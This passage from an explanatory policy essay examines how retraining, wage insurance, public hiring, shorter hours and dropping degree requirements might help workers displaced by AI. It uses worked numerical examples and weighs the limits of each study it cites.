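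In the model, this mismatch grows as AI spreads through workplaces. A planner who foresaw the fall in pay would avoid the mismatch. AI would reduce the value of the programming lessons even if only one student took them, so the problem differs from the familiar one in which students choose a field for its high salaries and forget that others are doing the same.

The paper's evidence for its central assumption is thin. Twenty educators rated how much AI would help to teach various skills, and a language model ranked the skills by how easily AI could replace them at work. Across 90 skills, the two rankings had a moderate correlation of 0.377. Skills with set procedures and checkable answers tended to score high on both, which plausibly explains the correlation. But educators and language models may simply share the same impressions of AI, so the result is better evidence of expectations than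 of future wages.

An extension of the model covers skills such as coding, where basic knowledge may become more useful while intermediate skill loses value. In that case, a planner can train students to the intermediate level when a short introduction or much more advanced study would serve them better.

Courses that do respond to vacancies also have this problem, because vacancies show only what employers want now. A three-month course is less likely to become outdated than a three-year one.

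### When retraining speeds up automation

People who retrain usually leave vacancies that other job seekers can fill. Seyed Morteza Emadi, who studies operations management at the University of North Carolina, built a model in which the employer may automate the old job instead of refilling it. The model, described in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The push to reskill workers displaced by AI could backfire*, treats retraining as a network of routes between occupations. Seats, instructors and certification slots limit how many people can take each route at once.

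In an invented example, an insurer employs 1,000 claims clerks at $50,000 each. AI could do a clerk's work for $52,000, so the insurer keeps the clerks. A new course then lets 200 of them leave to train as electricians. This makes clerks scarce, so the insurer has to raise pay to $53,000 to keep the rest. AI is now cheaper, and the insurer replaces the remaining 800 clerks. They all apply to the course, which has only 200 places.

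Emadi finds that extra training places backfire in this way only when three conditions hold together:

- The displaced workers all need the same retraining route.
- The technology is advanced enough that a small rise in labour costs speeds up its introduction.
- Too few people are already left doing the work by hand.

The insurer would pay the higher wage if AI cost $80,000 per clerk, but it would not have to if unemployed clerks were willing to work for $50,000. If the clerks could retrain for many different occupations, they would not all have to take the same course.

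The last condition makes this problem unlikely after mass layoffs, when many people would want the remaining clerical jobs. The problem is more plausible in an occupation that few people enter and that AI can almost take over. Emadi's argument is theoretical, so it gives a reason to check for this risk but doesn't establish how often extra courses have this effect.

Emadi proposes a levy on companies whose use of AI puts the most pressure on the retraining system, much like a congestion charge. In the example, a charge of $2,000 a year for each automated post would raise the cost of AI to $54,000, and the insurer would keep its 800 clerks until the course had room for them. A large company could achieve something similar by limiting how quickly its own departments introduce AI.

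The levy helps workers move only if the course leads to jobs. If the number of posts for electricians is fixed, the clerks will join the queue more gradually but will still compete for the same posts. They would at least keep their salaries longer, while the insurer and its customers would wait longer for any savings from AI.

### Insurance for people who move to worse-paid jobs

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone loses a job and takes another at lower pay. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* proposes a new kind of protection for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. An earlier wage insurance plan that Litan co-wrote, Brookings' *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* (2005), would have replaced half of a worker's lost earnings for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000 a year. It would have cost about $3.5 billion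 a year in total.

Under those rules, an analyst whose pay fell from $60,000 to $45,000 would receive $7,500 a year. One whose pay fell from $120,000 to $60,000 would reach the limit and receive $10,000, a sixth of the loss. The limit kept the plan affordable but gave little protection to people who had to leave a highly paid profession. Inflation has since made $10,000 worth considerably less.

The cost also depends on how many people claim. A budget of $3.5 billion pays 700,000 people an average of $5,000 each. If AI eliminated 25 million jobs over five years, and everyone affected found work at lower pay, about ten million people would receive payments at any time. At the same average, that would cost $50 billion a year.

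Wage insurance assumes there are other jobs to take, even if they pay less. Marketplace's *The case for wage insurance to offset future job disruption* (2024) discusses a study by three economists, who found that wage insurance helped displaced workers find new jobs and raised their total earnings. If jobs were scarce, some of these workers could be taking jobs that other people would otherwise have gotten, as happened with job-search help in France.

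Insurance could also reduce wasteful competition for expert posts. In the 100-post example, suppose all the applicants are displaced workers and anyone who ends up in the fallback job receives $10,000 in total. The expert post is then worth only $40,000 more than the fallback, so people stop taking the $10,000 course once 400 have trained, instead of 500. A cash payment to everybody, including those who win the posts, would leave the difference at $50,000, and 500 people would still train.

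Cash payments still help people when there are no jobs. In *Resilient by Design*, Marinescu proposes preparing for both brief joblessness and a wider shortage of jobs. People displaced by AI would get longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance, which make most sense if they are soon able to find work. Everyone would also get a small cash payment, funded by a tax on the digital sector, and the government could increase this payment if jobs became scarce throughout the economy.

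### Public hiring

A government can also create jobs directly. Brookings' *A people-first vision for the future of work* describes a future in which the gains from AI pay for small school classes, unhurried nurses, good care for older people and affordable therapy. People need these services, but many cannot afford them, so the number of jobs depends on how much the public is willing to pay. If a nurse costs $80,000 a year to employ, an extra $1 billion a year pays for 12,500 more nurses.

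Training and hiring support each other here. If a public clinic recruits nurses from private hospitals, the hospitals lose the staff that the clinic gains. If the government trains nurses but doesn't fund posts for them, some may not find work once the existing vacancies are filled.

Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wants a large public employment programme funded by a tax on companies that provide AI, with a higher rate on AI for big corporations than on AI for individuals. Revenue would grow with the use of AI, so the government could fund more public jobs as more people lost theirs. The tax is also meant to discourage automation by offsetting the payroll taxes that employers save when they replace a worker with AI. If it discouraged automation, it would raise less money for public jobs, but fewer people would need them.

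Edwards (2026) suggests letting unemployed people choose a public job instead of benefits, perhaps through a larger AmeriCorps, the US national service programme, or work on the census. Edwards thinks the main obstacle is health insurance, because Americans who get it through an employer face very high costs when they lose their job. Many of these public jobs would not be expert posts, so a laid-off accountant who counts households for the census would have an income but may still compete for the next accounting vacancy.

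Public posts can also attract wasteful competition if they pay much more than other work, as the examination candidates in Tamil Nadu showed. To avoid this, a government could offer more posts at ordinary wages.

### Shorter hours

Shorter hours can create jobs by spreading the same work over more people, but only if the amount of work stays roughly fixed. An office that needs 160 hours of analysis a week employs four analysts for 40 hours each. If the working week falls to 32 hours, it needs five. But if each analyst's weekly pay stays the same, an hour of analysis costs 25 percent more. With a demand elasticity of 1, the office then buys only 128 hours, which four analysts can supply. If pay falls in line with hours, the office can employ all five, but each earns a fifth less.

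Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) recommends drawing on experiments with four-day weeks in several countries, partly because shorter weeks may raise productivity as well as wellbeing. However, if four analysts do as much in 32 hours as they did in 40, their office has no reason to hire a fifth. The shorter week gives the analysts more free time but doesn't help the people waiting for a job there.

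RAISE US is also working with researchers on pilots of short-time compensation, which pays partial unemployment benefits to workers whose employer has cut their hours instead of laying some of them off. This works well when demand is likely to recover. If AI has permanently reduced the work, short-time compensation mostly delays the layoffs. It also favours people who already have jobs, while the American payroll data suggest that beginners have been hurt most.

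### Dropping degree requirements

When a job does not need a degree, dropping the degree requirement saves future applicants the cost of getting one. Maryland dropped the requirement for thousands of state jobs in 2022.

Suppose 200 graduates are competing for 100 posts, and the employer drops its degree requirement. Another 300 people who can do the work now apply for the same 100 posts, so each graduate's chance falls from one in two to one in five. But if the next 200 applicants no longer feel they need a $40,000 degree, they save $8 million between them. People who could never have afforded the degree also get a chance of a post.

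Those savings depend on the employer having another way to choose among 500 people. An employer that cannot judge ability may quietly go on preferring graduates, and applicants will go on getting degrees. Researchers at Harvard Business School and the Burning Glass Institute estimated in 2024 that dropping degree requirements had opened opportunities in fewer than one in 700 American hires in 2023. AI could make ability harder to judge by making applications look alike, unless employers use work trials or supervised tests. Employers might also replace the degree with several certificates, and applicants would then compete for those at a lower cost.

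### Plans that combine training with other measures

The Brookings plan divides policies into four groups. "Brakes" slow down automation, "steers" influence the choices of employers and workers, and "buffers" protect people from losing income. "Shifts" are larger changes, such as a shorter work week or public ownership of some of the wealth that AI creates. The plan mostly treats training as a buffer and warns that training does not directly produce good jobs.

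Where Brookings does recommend large-scale training, it chooses fields with chronic shortages, such as nursing and the building trades. As with sector programmes, this should keep displacement low at first. But Brookings wants to bring millions of workers into these fields, so a government would need to reduce course places as vacancies fell, allowing for people still in training.

Some limits on AI use protect expert jobs. In 2025, for instance, Illinois banned using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. Such a law can stop AI from replacing therapists, but it does not require anyone to employ more of them. If clinics have fixed budgets, training more therapists would still mean more competition for the same jobs.

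In the best-known proposal for steering AI, *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call for AI that makes human skill and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. According to Brookings, their suggested methods include government purchasing and a tax code that treats labour more like capital. If this worked, training would add more to output, because skilled people could do more with what they had learned. It would add jobs only if customers responded to better or cheaper services by buying enough of them.

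*Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, also argues that governments should help workers now, before they know how many jobs AI will eliminate. The centre's proposals draw on experience with Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme that began more than 60 years ago to help people who lost jobs to imports. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) concludes that the programme failed to reach many of those people, and recommends limiting job losses as well as helping people afterwards.

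Ordinary unemployment insurance has a similar problem. Almost 75 percent of potentially eligible unemployed Americans did not apply for it in 2022, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. Some were confused about the rules, and others found the process too complicated. People can rarely afford a long training course without some income. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* would therefore guarantee a minimum benefit nationwide and extend support automatically when layoffs rise. It would also add wage insurance for older and mid-career workers, because retraining may not fully replace the income they lost.

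Solon and Gramm draw the opposite lesson from the past. They argue that earlier programmes did little for people changing jobs and raised costs for everyone else, so larger ones could leave millions idle. Their objection is strongest against programmes that people joined without benefiting, and weaker against those that never reached the people they were for, because simpler rules might have helped there.

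### The case for training widely

Raimondo accepts that traditional retraining is often ineffective, but in Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI*, she argues that rebuilding the training system would work better than slowing AI down or paying everyone a basic income. Supporters of broad training have several good arguments, even if some trainees gain at others' expense.

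A person who gets a better job by taking a course is better off, and it would be odd to advise them against the course because someone else wanted the job. A government may also care who gains. If a course moves $5,000 a year from someone earning $100,000 to someone earning $20,000, total income is the same, but the money probably does more good.

Free training can also make competition for jobs fairer. When jobs go to people who have taken a $10,000 course, applicants who cannot afford it have little chance, however able they are. Paying their fees does not create jobs, but it gives them a better chance at existing ones and may help employers find better people. This is a stronger argument for funding people who could not otherwise train than for funding everybody.

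The need for help is also uneven. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* that 37.1 million American workers are highly exposed to AI. About 26.5 million of them are in jobs whose holders tend to be well placed to change work. A programme open to all 37.1 million could spend much of its money on people who would have managed without it.

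Another argument is that a country should have trained people ready in case demand for their skills grows. Suppose a course costs $20,000 and adds $100,000 to a person's output if demand rises, but nothing otherwise. Training in advance is then worthwhile if the chance of a rise is more than 20 percent. In Norway, firms took years to adopt methods that used the extra graduates, so requiring vacancies to exist on the day a course ends would be too strict a test.

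The argument for readiness is strongest for skills that take a long time to learn. If demand for an AI certificate rises, colleges can teach it within months, so there is little reason to train people before anyone needs them. A shortage of radiologists would take many years to fix. But longer training also leaves more time for AI to change the work before the student qualifies.

Education also has benefits beyond pay. *Training for Obsolescence?* cites research linking schooling to better health, more stable families and greater trust in other people. These benefits could justify training that never leads to an expert post, and one person's better health does not usually worsen anyone else's. But the research concerns years of schooling, and a six-week course in using AI may have no comparable effect. Part of the benefit may also come from the higher income and status that schooling brings,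 and if the number of posts is fixed, other people may lose what one person gains.

A government that wanted these wider benefits would probably choose different courses. The 20 educators in the same paper thought AI would help less in teaching qualities like perseverance and ethical reasoning than in teaching other skills. The paper warns that schools may neglect these qualities because nobody measures them well, especially if AI tools remove the difficult work that builds students' persistence.
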